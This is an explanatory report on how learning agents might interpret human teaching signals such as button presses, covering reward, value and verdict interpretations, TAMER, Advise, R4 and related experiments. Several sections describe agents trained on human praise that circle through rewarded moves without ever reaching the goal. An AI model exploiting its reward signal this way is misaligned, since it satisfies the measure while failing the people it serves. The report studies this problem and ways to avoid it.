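# How a learning agent should interpret human teaching signals whose meaning is not specified

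## The problem: a teaching signal does not say how to learn from it

People can teach a machine without programming it. They show it what to do, tell it, correct it, press a button when it does well, or wince when it does badly. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine English much as one teaches a child. A teaching signal is anything a person does that a learning agent (a robot or program that changes its behaviour with experience) learns from, whether or not the person meant to teach. The signal doesn't specify how the agent should learn from it, so someone has to assume how it relates to the behaviour the person wants. This assumption, called an interpretation, determines how the agent updates its behaviour.

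A robot is in a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The goal is cell 4, but the robot does not know this. At each step it moves one cell left or right (a left move in cell 1 leaves it where it is), and a run ends when it reaches cell 4. A person watching presses a button marked "+" when the robot moves right and does nothing when it moves left. What should the press change in the robot?

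The robot could treat each press as a reward and try to collect as much reward as possible over time. It could instead treat the press as the person's estimate of the move's total long-run value, and pick the move with the highest expected press. It could take the press to mean that moving right was correct in that cell, or only that it was better than what the robot usually does there. The press could also be evidence about what the person wants, since someone who wanted the robot in cell 1 would be unlikely to have pressed. If nobody has told the robot that "+" means approval, it has to learn that too.

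Researchers have built algorithms on all of these answers. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) observe that designers usually equate human feedback with some quantity from reinforcement learning, and that each choice produces a different update rule. The field has not converged since then, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents reward, policy label and advantage as competing interpretations.

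### Reinforcement learning in four cells

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The robot's state, s, is the cell it occupies, and its action, a, is "left" or "right". The robot chooses actions using its policy, π, where π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A robot that chooses by coin toss at every step has π(2, right) = 0.5.

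For the remaining terms, leave the person out for a moment and suppose that a programmer has written a reward function R(s, a), which pays 1 for the step into cell 4 and 0 for any other step. Reward is the number the robot receives at one step. Return is the discounted sum of rewards from that step onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal gets a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, while one that starts from cell 3 gets 1. With γ = 0, the robot is myopic and considers only the next reward, so in cells 1 and 2 it has no reason to prefer either direction.

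The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s when the robot follows its policy from the start. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′),

where s′ is the cell in which the move ends. (Where chance plays a part, one averages V over the possible next states.) For a robot that always moves right, Q(2, right) is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A single step left followed by the usual march right gives Q(2, left) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the detour delays the reward by two steps.

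The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Unlike the reward, the advantage changes as the robot learns. For the coin-tossing robot, V(2) is about 0.52 and Q(2, right) is about 0.66, so moving right from cell 2 has an advantage of roughly 0.14. For the robot that already moves right every time, the same move has an advantage of exactly zero.

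When a person teaches the robot and the programmer supplies no reward function, the robot's only teaching signal is a button press. The press might stand for the reward r, the action value Q, the advantage A, or none of them, and the mathematics does not determine which.

### Kinds of signal

A press is only one way to teach this robot. The table lists six kinds of signal and something that each leaves unclear.

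| Kind of signal | In the row of cells | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person steers the robot from cell 1 to cell 4 | Whether to copy the moves or only reach the same place |
| Instruction | She says "go right" before it moves | Whether this holds for one step or from now on |
| Correction | It moves left and she says "no, right" | Whether left is wrong everywhere or only here |
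| Evaluative feedback | She presses "+" after a move right | What the move was better than |
| Comparison | She watches two runs and picks one | Which difference between them decided it |
| Unintended reaction | She frowns as it moves left | Whether the frown concerns the robot at all |

Najar and Chetouani sort signals by how the person produces them. A demonstration requires the person to carry out the task, and they call everything she can communicate without doing so advice. Some advice is general, such as a rule she writes down before learning begins. Advice that depends on the moment is guidance if it concerns the next action and feedback if it concerns a past one. Feedback is evaluative when it only judges the action and corrective when it also supplies the right one. Comparisons between whole runs count as evaluative feedback in this scheme because they rank behaviour without showing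 anything better.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions rather than in a tree. One dimension is intent. A person may mean to evaluate, instruct or describe, or may give feedback without intending to, like someone who grimaces while a household robot cleans badly. Another dimension separates absolute signals, which concern a single piece of behaviour, from relative ones, which compare two or more. The paper classes corrections as relative, because they refer to what the agent has just done, and demonstrations as absolute.

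In this report, an explicit signal is one that a person produces in order to influence the agent. An implicit signal carries information without that intention, and may be hard even for people to interpret, since people can smile at a blunder as easily as at a success. Metz and colleagues instead call a signal explicit if software can use it directly, like the position of a slider, and implicit if a model has to translate it first. A spoken "well done" is therefore implicit by their definition but explicit by ours, because the speaker means to influence the agent. The signals they classify as having the intent "none" are closest to what we call implicit.

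People who work with today's language-model agents mix these kinds of signal freely. In the experiments of *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), experts could message the agent, edit its files, adjust its plan, revise the criteria for checking its work and leave inline comments. Learning from all these actions added 3.0% to the gains on writing tasks and 7.6% on data visualisation, compared with learning from messages alone. Edits therefore carry information, but they don't include the reason for the correction, so the agent still has to guess whether the expert fixed an error or followed a personal preference.

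### Why no agent can do without an interpretation

A designer who just lets the robot learn from the button still makes assumptions about what a press means, even if the code never states them. The simplest program for this keeps a table with one number for each cell and move, adds 1 to the latest entry whenever a press arrives, and picks the move with the higher number. Using this program means assuming that a press concerns the last move, that it has no bearing on any other cell, that ten presses are ten times as good as one, and that silence changes nothing. Disconnecting the button also amounts to an assumption, that presses have nothing to do with what the person wants.

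*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) argues that any algorithm that derives a policy from interaction with a teacher rests on an interpretation of the teacher's behaviour, whether or not its designer stated one. "Imitate the teacher" is one such interpretation, and it can be wrong. A teacher who eats candy in front of the television may not want the robot to do the same, and certainly does not want it to conclude that the goal is to damage teeth and find a more efficient way to do so. Treating the behaviour as a noisy attempt at some goal would not fix this, because the teacher is not failing at anything. "Maximise positive presses minus negative ones" is also an interpretation, and it too needs checking against what people do. Cederborg does not expect anyone to find a perfect interpretation, but some are more accurate than others, and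 they can be compared because the system has a known purpose, which is to do what the teacher would like.

Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) argue in *A social learning formalism for learners trying to figure out* that demonstrations, facial expressions and glances have no "crisply specified meaning" for the learner to decode. They therefore call every learning algorithm an "interpretation hypothesis", a guess about how signals relate to what a well-informed teacher would want. Treating the interpretation as a guess lets an agent revise it when observations count against it, which the agent can't do if its designer assumed the interpretation without noticing.

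The teacher is often poorly placed to settle the matter. *Grounding Insight* (2026) points out that most human teachers cannot see how their signals affect the robot and are often unsure whether it is learning at all. They therefore cannot easily fit their signals to the update rule.

The choice matters because the robot never optimises what the person has in mind. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) distinguish the learning objective, which the designer gives the agent, from the task objective, by which the person ultimately judges the agent. In their example, which is close to the four cells, a trainer rewards every action that brings a robot nearer to her and withholds reward otherwise. If the learning objective is to gather as much reward as possible, the robot can achieve it and still fail at the task, for instance by circling through rewarded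 moves without ever reaching her.

### Four questions in one press

An interpretation has to answer several questions at once, and designers often answer them without separating them.

**Which behaviour does the signal refer to?** The most obvious difficulty is reaction time. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method for training agents through approval and disapproval. They tested it on a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each action separately. They therefore assumed that each button press was aimed at one recent step, and divided the credit among the steps by how likely each was to be the target. They ruled out delays under 0.2 seconds, based on research on human response times, and for the car spread the probability evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. For a physical robot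 named Nexi, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, widened the range to 0.2–0.8 seconds. Both ranges are working assumptions about button presses, and neither experiment measured the actual delays.

Suppose the robot in the row of cells moves every 0.3 seconds, and the person presses "+" just as it completes the sequence right, left, right. If delays are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the latest move overlaps that range for 0.1 of its 0.6 seconds and gets one sixth of the credit. The first move right gets a third, and the remaining half goes to the left move, which the person did not want. At several seconds per move, this problem largely disappears because only one move fits in the range.

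An agent that ignores the delay in human feedback can do worse than one with no teacher. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback could make existing learning algorithms perform worse when the agent treated late signals as immediate. An algorithm that allowed for delay succeeded, even when the real delays followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applies the same kind of delay weighting to spoken feedback.

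It can also be unclear which behavior a person is judging. Nexi's body lagged behind its decisions, so the trainer could be judging one movement when the robot had already recorded the next. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that the trainer could respond to a particular one. But a trainer may be praising more than one action, such as the last few moves, the whole run, or the way the robot has behaved all afternoon.

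**What does the person compare the behaviour with?** Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine a teacher with a plus button and a minus button. She might, for example, compare an action with the best one she has seen so far, the optimal action, or the learner's previous two or seven actions. On limited data, these comparisons suggest quite different policy updates. They also predict different button presses. If the robot moves right from cell 2 for the tenth time, a person who compares the move with the optimal action should press as she did at first, while one who compares it with the robot's recent moves has less and less reason to.

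**How far does the signal generalise?** A "+" in cell 2 might apply to cell 2 alone, to moving right anywhere, or to approaching cell 4. These three readings coincide until somebody moves the goal to cell 1. Designers settle this partly by how they represent the task. Nexi's software predicted the trainer's feedback from similar past situations but kept a separate record for each action, so praise for moving forward affected its predictions for moving forward in nearby positions but not for turning. The range of possible meanings grows with more capable agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken inference about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of the help a person will accept, and warns against treating these as interchangeable.

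**What does silence mean?** *Learning Something from Nothing* stresses that trainers can always withhold feedback. In the four-cell example, the robot only ever gets silence for moving left. Knox and Stone's 2009 agents skipped the update when no signal came, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention or already be satisfied. The meaning of silence also depends on what the trainer compares the robot's behavior with. Suppose the robot has walked straight to cell 4 ten times and the presses stop. The robot can't tell from the silence whether the trainer is comparing each run with the last few and sees nothing new to praise, or has left the room.

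## First view: the signal is a reward or a value to maximise

The most direct interpretation treats a press as a number from a reward function. A "+" counts as 1, silence as 0 and a press on a "−" button as −1, and the robot learns to maximise its return. The designer needs no model of the teacher and can pass the numbers to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one such algorithm, which learned to control a simulated prosthetic arm from human reward alone, without modelling how people produce that reward.

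This view also lets a person state a goal once and leave the route to the robot. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that with a discount factor of 1 a reward function can describe the goal itself, for instance by giving 0 for the step that reaches it and −1 for every other step. Unlike a robot that has only learned which moves earn praise, a robot that plans with such a function may find a better route than the teacher knows, and can plan another if something blocks the usual one.

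### From Cobot to a sum of two rewards

An early test took place in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world whose users chat and type verbs to act things out. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program that ran there as a character. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment. The algorithm credited each signal to the latest action and passed some of it back to earlier ones, as it would with any other reward. Because users wanted different things, Cobot learned separate values for each user and combined the policies it had learned for those in the room.

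Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one signal for every 20 actions. Where a user had clear preferences, Cobot learned a policy that matched them. But its average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the same five months, even where it had learned users' preferences. Isbell and colleagues explain that users grew bored with actions they had once liked, and that satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

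Cobot learned from people alone. When the task already has a programmed reward R, a designer can add the human reward H to it:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a)

The weight β sets how much the person's signals count. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) studies agents that learn from a person first and from the task's reward afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), the agent learns from both at the same time. More recently, a 2024 method called GUIDE combines a continuous human score between −1 and 1 directly with a sparse reward at the end of the task. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) builds on this method.

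Adding a second reward can change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the classic exception. The best policy stays the same if each state s has a fixed number Φ(s), called its potential, and the added reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the row of cells, a potential that rises towards cell 4 rewards the robot for stepping right and penalises it for stepping left, so it gains nothing by walking to and fro. If a person instead presses "+" for right moves and ignores left moves, the robot can gain reward by walking to and fro, because stepping left carries no penalty.

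### How praise can keep the robot from the goal

Suppose the robot is in cell 3, every right move earns 1, every left move earns 0, and γ = 0.9. If it moves right, it collects 1 and the run ends. If it moves left to cell 2, then right to cell 3, and repeats this forever, it collects

0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + 0 + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74.

The robot therefore never finishes, even though the person praised it only for moving towards the goal. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions with net positive feedback. Knox and Stone call it a positive circuit.

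For a general discount factor, looping earns γ / (1 − γ²). This exceeds 1 when γ² + γ > 1, that is, when γ is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Extra praise at the goal helps only if it exceeds the loop's return, so the person would have to press five times for the final move at γ = 0.9 and fifty times at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the loop's return is infinite, so no finite reward for finishing can exceed it.

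A programmed reward for reaching cell 4 doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If R gives 1 for the final step and the presses are weighted by β, finishing from cell 3 yields 1 + β, while looping yields 4.74β at γ = 0.9. Looping therefore yields more once β exceeds about 0.27.

Punishing left moves solves this if the punishment is strong enough. With −1 for each left move and γ = 0.9, the loop's return is −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + …, or about −0.53, and finishing is better at any discount factor. With any punishment milder than −0.71 at γ = 0.9, the loop still has a higher return than the goal. In a larger task, the person would also have to do this for every loop the robot might discover, which Knox and Stone suspect is "severely unnatural for a trainer".

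Existing data on human trainers gave Knox and Stone reason to worry. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst, and 69.8% of all signals were positive. Knox and Stone checked 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. In total, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than punishment. Ho and colleagues later found experimental evidence that people create reward cycles.

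### TAMER: predict the feedback and choose the next action

TAMER avoids these loops by considering only the next action. It first divides each signal among recent state-action pairs to allow for the person's reaction time, then labels each pair with the total it receives.

Once a pair is too old to receive any more credit, TAMER uses it as a training example for a model of the person's feedback, Ĥ(s, a). This is supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples, and the designer can choose any suitable model. Knox and Stone recommend one that generalises to pairs the person hasn't judged, and that gives more weight to recent examples because the person's standards may change during the session.

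TAMER then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. In cell 3, if the model predicts 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left, the robot moves right and finishes. Moving left would let the robot collect praise endlessly, but this doesn't affect the choice because TAMER never adds up future feedback.

With γ = 0, the reward interpretation becomes an action-value interpretation, because later rewards drop out of the action value and Q(s, a) = R(s, a). A model that predicts the next reward therefore also predicts action value, and the same program fits two descriptions of the teacher. In the first, the press is a reward and the robot ignores all later rewards. In the second, the press already includes the person's judgement of where the move will lead, so the robot doesn't need to look further ahead. The second description better explains why such short-sighted agents can learn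 tasks that take many steps.

The drawback of TAMER is that the person has to teach the route rather than the goal. Its model can represent which moves earn approval but not the purpose behind them, so Knox and Stone say the trainer has to "micromanage" the agent. *A Unified Framework* classes TAMER as replacing the task reward rather than adding to it. COACH, a later method, instead treats the same signal as an advantage.

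TAMER was the extreme case of a wider habit of discounting human reward heavily. With programmed rewards, researchers rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that everyone who had worked with human reward had discounted more heavily than was usual, with factors of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 in two other projects and 0.9 in two more. The simulated prosthetic arm seems to be an exception at 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. Before Knox and Stone, nobody had pointed out or justified this pattern.

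### Six experiments on looking ahead

Knox and Stone tested whether the habit was a good one in the six experiments of *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In the grid world, volunteers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, using one key for reward and one for punishment. The shortest route took 19 moves, and each move lasted about 0.8 seconds. In mountain car, a simulated car has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Some tasks were episodic, meaning that a run ended at the goal and no later reward counted towards it. Others were continuing, meaning that the agent returned to the start after reaching the goal and rewards kept accumulating.

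| Task | At the goal | Planning | Discount factors | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Run ends | Local | 15 values from 0 to 1 | 19, from earlier recordings |
| Grid world | Run ends | Whole grid | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | 42 |
| Grid world | Back to start | Whole grid | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | 107 |
| Grid world | Back to start, or run ends (local only) | Whole grid or local | 0.99 | 59 |
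| Mountain car | Back to start | Local | 15 values from 0 to 1 | The same 19 |
| Grid world with a pit | Run ends or back to start | Whole grid or local | 0.99 | 59 |

For whole-grid planning, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER. It learns the model Ĥ as TAMER does, but then treats Ĥ as a reward function and plans with it. About 40 times per move, it recalculates the value of every cell using

V(s) = max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)].

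In a maze this small, the robot therefore follows a nearly optimal policy for the current model of human reward. If it fails, the cause is the objective it maximises rather than poor optimisation.

**When the run ends at the goal, looking ahead hurts performance.** In the first mountain car experiment, Knox and Stone trained an agent on each of 19 models of human reward from earlier TAMER sessions, for 4,000 runs each. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted human reward with a discount factor of 1 than with 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with a discount factor of 1 and saw each one driving in circles. However, the trainers had taught agents that considered only the next reward, and they might have given different rewards if they had seen these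 agents circling.

The first grid-world experiment dealt with this objection by letting people train each agent at the discount factor it actually used. Training stopped after five successful runs or 300 moves. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. The difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was large (p = 0.0006), that between 0 and 0.9 was smaller (p = 0.03), and that between 0 and 0.7 was not statistically significant. With only 7 to 10 trainers at each setting, the experiment could not have detected a modest effect.

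The trainers did adapt, but usually not enough. All of them gave mostly positive reward at a discount factor of 0, while most gave mostly negative reward at 0.99 and 1. One trainer at 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the agents that did. In 35 of the 42 reward models (83.3%), Knox and Stone found at least one loop that would keep an agent with a discount factor of 1 from the goal. Even among trainers who gave mostly punishment, half had created such a loop. (Their 2013 paper puts the share of trainers with a loop at 66.7%, which in the later article is the share who gave mostly positive reward.)

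**When the task continues, looking ahead works.** Suppose the final step in the four-cell example now takes the robot back to cell 1. A robot that always moves right then earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 4.74 for looping between cells 2 and 3. Moving right gives the higher return at every discount factor below 1. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy of a continuing task unchanged, so a trainer who is equally over-generous at every step does no harm. In a task that ends, that generosity gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

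The experiment supported this. Agents in the continuing maze did about equally well at discount factors below 1, with the highest rate of full success at 0.99. Knox and Stone first reported this work in 2013 in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* and described it as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from human reward.

Knox and Stone ran two further tests of what the agents had learned. In the first, they started the 19 agents that had succeeded with a discount factor of 0.99 from each of ten cells off the best route, and 18 reached the goal from all ten. In the second, an obstacle blocked the best route, and 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none at lower settings. A detour requires some knowledge of where the goal is, so this result is the best evidence in these experiments for the main promise of the reward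 view. The first test is weaker evidence because agents with different discount factors may have visited those ten cells a different number of times during training.

**The problem returns with local planning.** VI-TAMER can recalculate every cell because there are only 30. In a realistic task, an agent has to concentrate on states near its current one, as many standard algorithms do. Knox and Stone tested this with a variant of VI-TAMER that repeatedly simulates possible paths of 40 moves from the robot's current position. In the continuing maze with a discount factor of 0.99, the original took an average of 93 moves to first reach the goal, and the local variant took 272.

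They suspect that generous trainers are again the cause. All values start at zero, and mostly positive reward raises the values of the states that the agent updates. Recently visited states therefore have higher values than unvisited ones, and the agent returns to them. It may stay away from the goal, which gives the trainer no chance to reward the moves that lead there. Making the task continuing rather than episodic did not clearly help the local planner in the maze, though it may have made its learning more stable. Of the agents that managed a perfect run early on, 37% later relapsed in the continuing version and 78% in the episodic one, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold.

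In the second mountain car experiment, the continuing version was better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 moves per run at 0.3 and 153 at 0.99. But the agents still performed especially badly above 0.9. Average performance was best at 0.7, but not significantly better than at 0.

The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. In an episodic task without the pit, a trainer can get an agent to the goal by punishing everything, since the agent then ends the run as quickly as possible. The pit makes this strategy fail because falling in is the quickest way to end the run. Whole-grid planning in a continuing task again gave the best results. In the episodic version, the local planner did better than the whole-grid planner, probably because it was worse at finding loops that accumulate reward, which shows that a more capable planner can produce worse behaviour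 when the objective is wrong.

Knox and Stone therefore recommend that an agent learning from human reward either consider only immediate reward or treat its task as continuing. They prefer the immediate-reward approach for practical applications because they had no solution for local planning. Their results come from two simple tasks, and they warn that a different interface or different instructions might change the results.

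### Trusting the order of the scores

Recent methods still maximise a reward but no longer assume that people's scores measure it accurately. Ji and Chen use recordings from GUIDE, in which 50 people continuously scored agents that were learning three visual games (bowling, searching for treasure, and hide and seek). Similar behaviour often received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen think that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to make progress. Their plots clearly show the inconsistency but not its cause, since tired or distracted people would also score inconsistently.

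Their method, Pref-GUIDE, assumes that a person's standard stays roughly constant for a few seconds. It takes ten consecutive clips, covering about five seconds, and compares the scores of all 45 possible pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records no preference. Otherwise it records that the person preferred the clip with the higher score. It then fits a reward model r so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

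P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into numerical scores. The agent keeps learning from r after the person has left. In a second version, called Voting, the reward models of all 50 people compare each pair of clips, and the average of their votes becomes the training label for a new model.

With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt, so using only the order of the scores did not make up for poor feedback. The voting version did best with both groups, and in the treasure hunt and hide and seek it also beat rewards designed by experts. The preferences in the study came from scores that people gave for another purpose, and nobody compared two clips directly. The gains show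 that those scores contain more usable information than GUIDE extracted.

Comparing short clips does not by itself prevent reward cycles. The formula depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B), so adding 10 to every clip's reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. But in a task that ends at the goal, the same addition could let the agent collect more reward by looping than by reaching the goal.

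Ratings of complete runs can help with this, because the person judges the loop itself. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, which learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". R4 picks one run with each rating, predicts the runs' returns with its reward model, and ranks the runs by those returns. It then adjusts the model to reduce the mean squared difference between the runs' ranks and their ratings. For example, if three runs are rated 1, 2 and 0 but ranked 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation of ranking, so that small changes to the model produce small changes in the error.

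In the row of cells, suppose someone rates a direct step from cell 3 to the goal as "good" and the run left, right, left, right as "bad". If the reward were 1 for every right move and 0 for every left move, the bad run would have a return of 0.9 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.63 at γ = 0.9, against 1 for the good run. R4 would have to reject that reward function because it puts the runs in the wrong order. This protection covers only the runs that people have rated.

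Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's error is lowest for exactly those reward functions that rank the runs consistently with their ratings. The proof assumes that the person has a fixed reward function, that the model can represent it, and that the person sorts runs into classes without error. Many reward functions can produce the same order, so R4 does not guarantee a unique answer.

They tested R4 with eight people, who gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. The participants used 4 to 12 classes and sometimes put only one run in a class. R4 still learned faster and reached higher returns than an earlier rating-based method in both tasks (p < 0.006), and did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. Those returns were calculated with the reward function built into each task, and the participants often gave different ratings to runs that this function scored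 about the same. The experiment therefore shows that R4 can learn a standard task from inconsistent ratings, but it does not show whether its agents behaved as the participants wanted.

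## Second view: the signal is a verdict on the agent's behaviour

A press can also be a comment on what the robot has just done. Pressing "+" ten times for the same move then makes the robot more certain that the move was right, but does not give it ten units of reward. The robot gains nothing by going back to hear the same comment again, so it has no reason to loop. According to *A Unified Framework*, the central theoretical contribution of this line of research is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

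Researchers have proposed two standards the person may use to judge an action. She may compare it with the policy she wants the robot to learn, in which case the action is right or wrong whatever the robot usually does. Or she may compare it with the robot's usual behaviour, so she may praise a move early in training and criticise the same move later, once the robot usually does better.

### Right or wrong

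Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), introduced Advise, an algorithm that treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action just taken. People make mistakes, so Advise assumes that each label agrees with the optimal policy with probability C, independently of the other labels. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for one action in one state. The probability that the action is optimal is then

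P(optimal) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ].

This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. If the teacher is right 80% of the time (C = 0.8), the probability that the move was optimal is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 after one net positive press. After three, it is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. Thirteen "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones give the same result, because opposite labels cancel. With C = 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 because the teacher is labelling moves at random.

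If each state has only one optimal action, labels on the other actions also affect the probability that action a is optimal. That probability is proportional to C raised to the power Δ for a, times (1 − C) raised to the sum of Δ over all other actions. In cell 2, one "right" for moving right and one "wrong" for moving left give odds of 16 to 1 that moving right is optimal, a probability of about 94%.

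Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the task's programmed reward. That algorithm estimates the probability that each action is best, and the agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones Advise estimates from the person's feedback. Where the person has given little feedback, the agent relies mostly on its own experience.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert each label into a number. Reward shaping adds the number to the task's reward. Action biasing adds it to the action values only when the agent chooses an action, and under control sharing the agent sometimes picks its action using the human numbers alone. The table shows how much each method improved on an agent without a teacher over 300 games, as a share of the maximum possible reward. A negative score means the agent did worse with the teacher than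 without one.

| Simulated teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always right | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, right 55% of the time | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Labels one action in ten, always right | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
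| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Labels half of all actions, right 80% of the time | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The original table gives parameter values for the second and third teachers that contradict its own headings. The rows here follow the headings, which agree with the discussion in the paper.)

Advise had the best score in six of the eight cases and never scored noticeably below the agent without a teacher. With reward shaping, Griffith and colleagues had to make each label worth only 1 point in Frogger, because larger values sent the agent into the familiar loops.

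The comparison favours Advise because the simulated teacher produced labels exactly as Advise assumes, and Advise was given the true value of C. Griffith and colleagues also tuned the other methods for the perfect teacher and did not retune them. But those methods have three settings that depend on both the task and the teacher, while Advise has one, which depends only on the teacher. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, the three other methods had almost no effect at their old settings, while Advise still helped.

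A wrong estimate of C can waste good feedback. When the true value was 0.8 and Advise assumed 0.55, it learned little faster than an agent with no teacher. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can produce a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) extends Advise to estimate C separately for each teacher during learning. In its simulations, a reliably wrong teacher is as useful as a reliably right one, once the agent knows which is which. For a teacher with C = 0.2, three net "wrong" labels make it 98.5% likely that the action was optimal. Fixing C at 0.8 for every teacher severely harmed learning.

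### What an agent can infer from silence

Advise learns nothing from an action that gets no label. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that this discards information, because people differ in when they withhold feedback. If a dog trainer gives treats but never scolds, withholding a treat suggests that the dog did something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds means that the dog did well.

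They model a trainer with three numbers. The error rate ε is the probability that she misjudges an action. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. This gives the likelihood of each response:

| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
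|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

A reward-focused trainer usually praises right actions and ignores wrong ones. If μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and the error rate is 5%, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a right action and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore about six times as likely after a wrong action, and an agent that started from even odds should respond to silence by putting the chance that it acted correctly at 14%.

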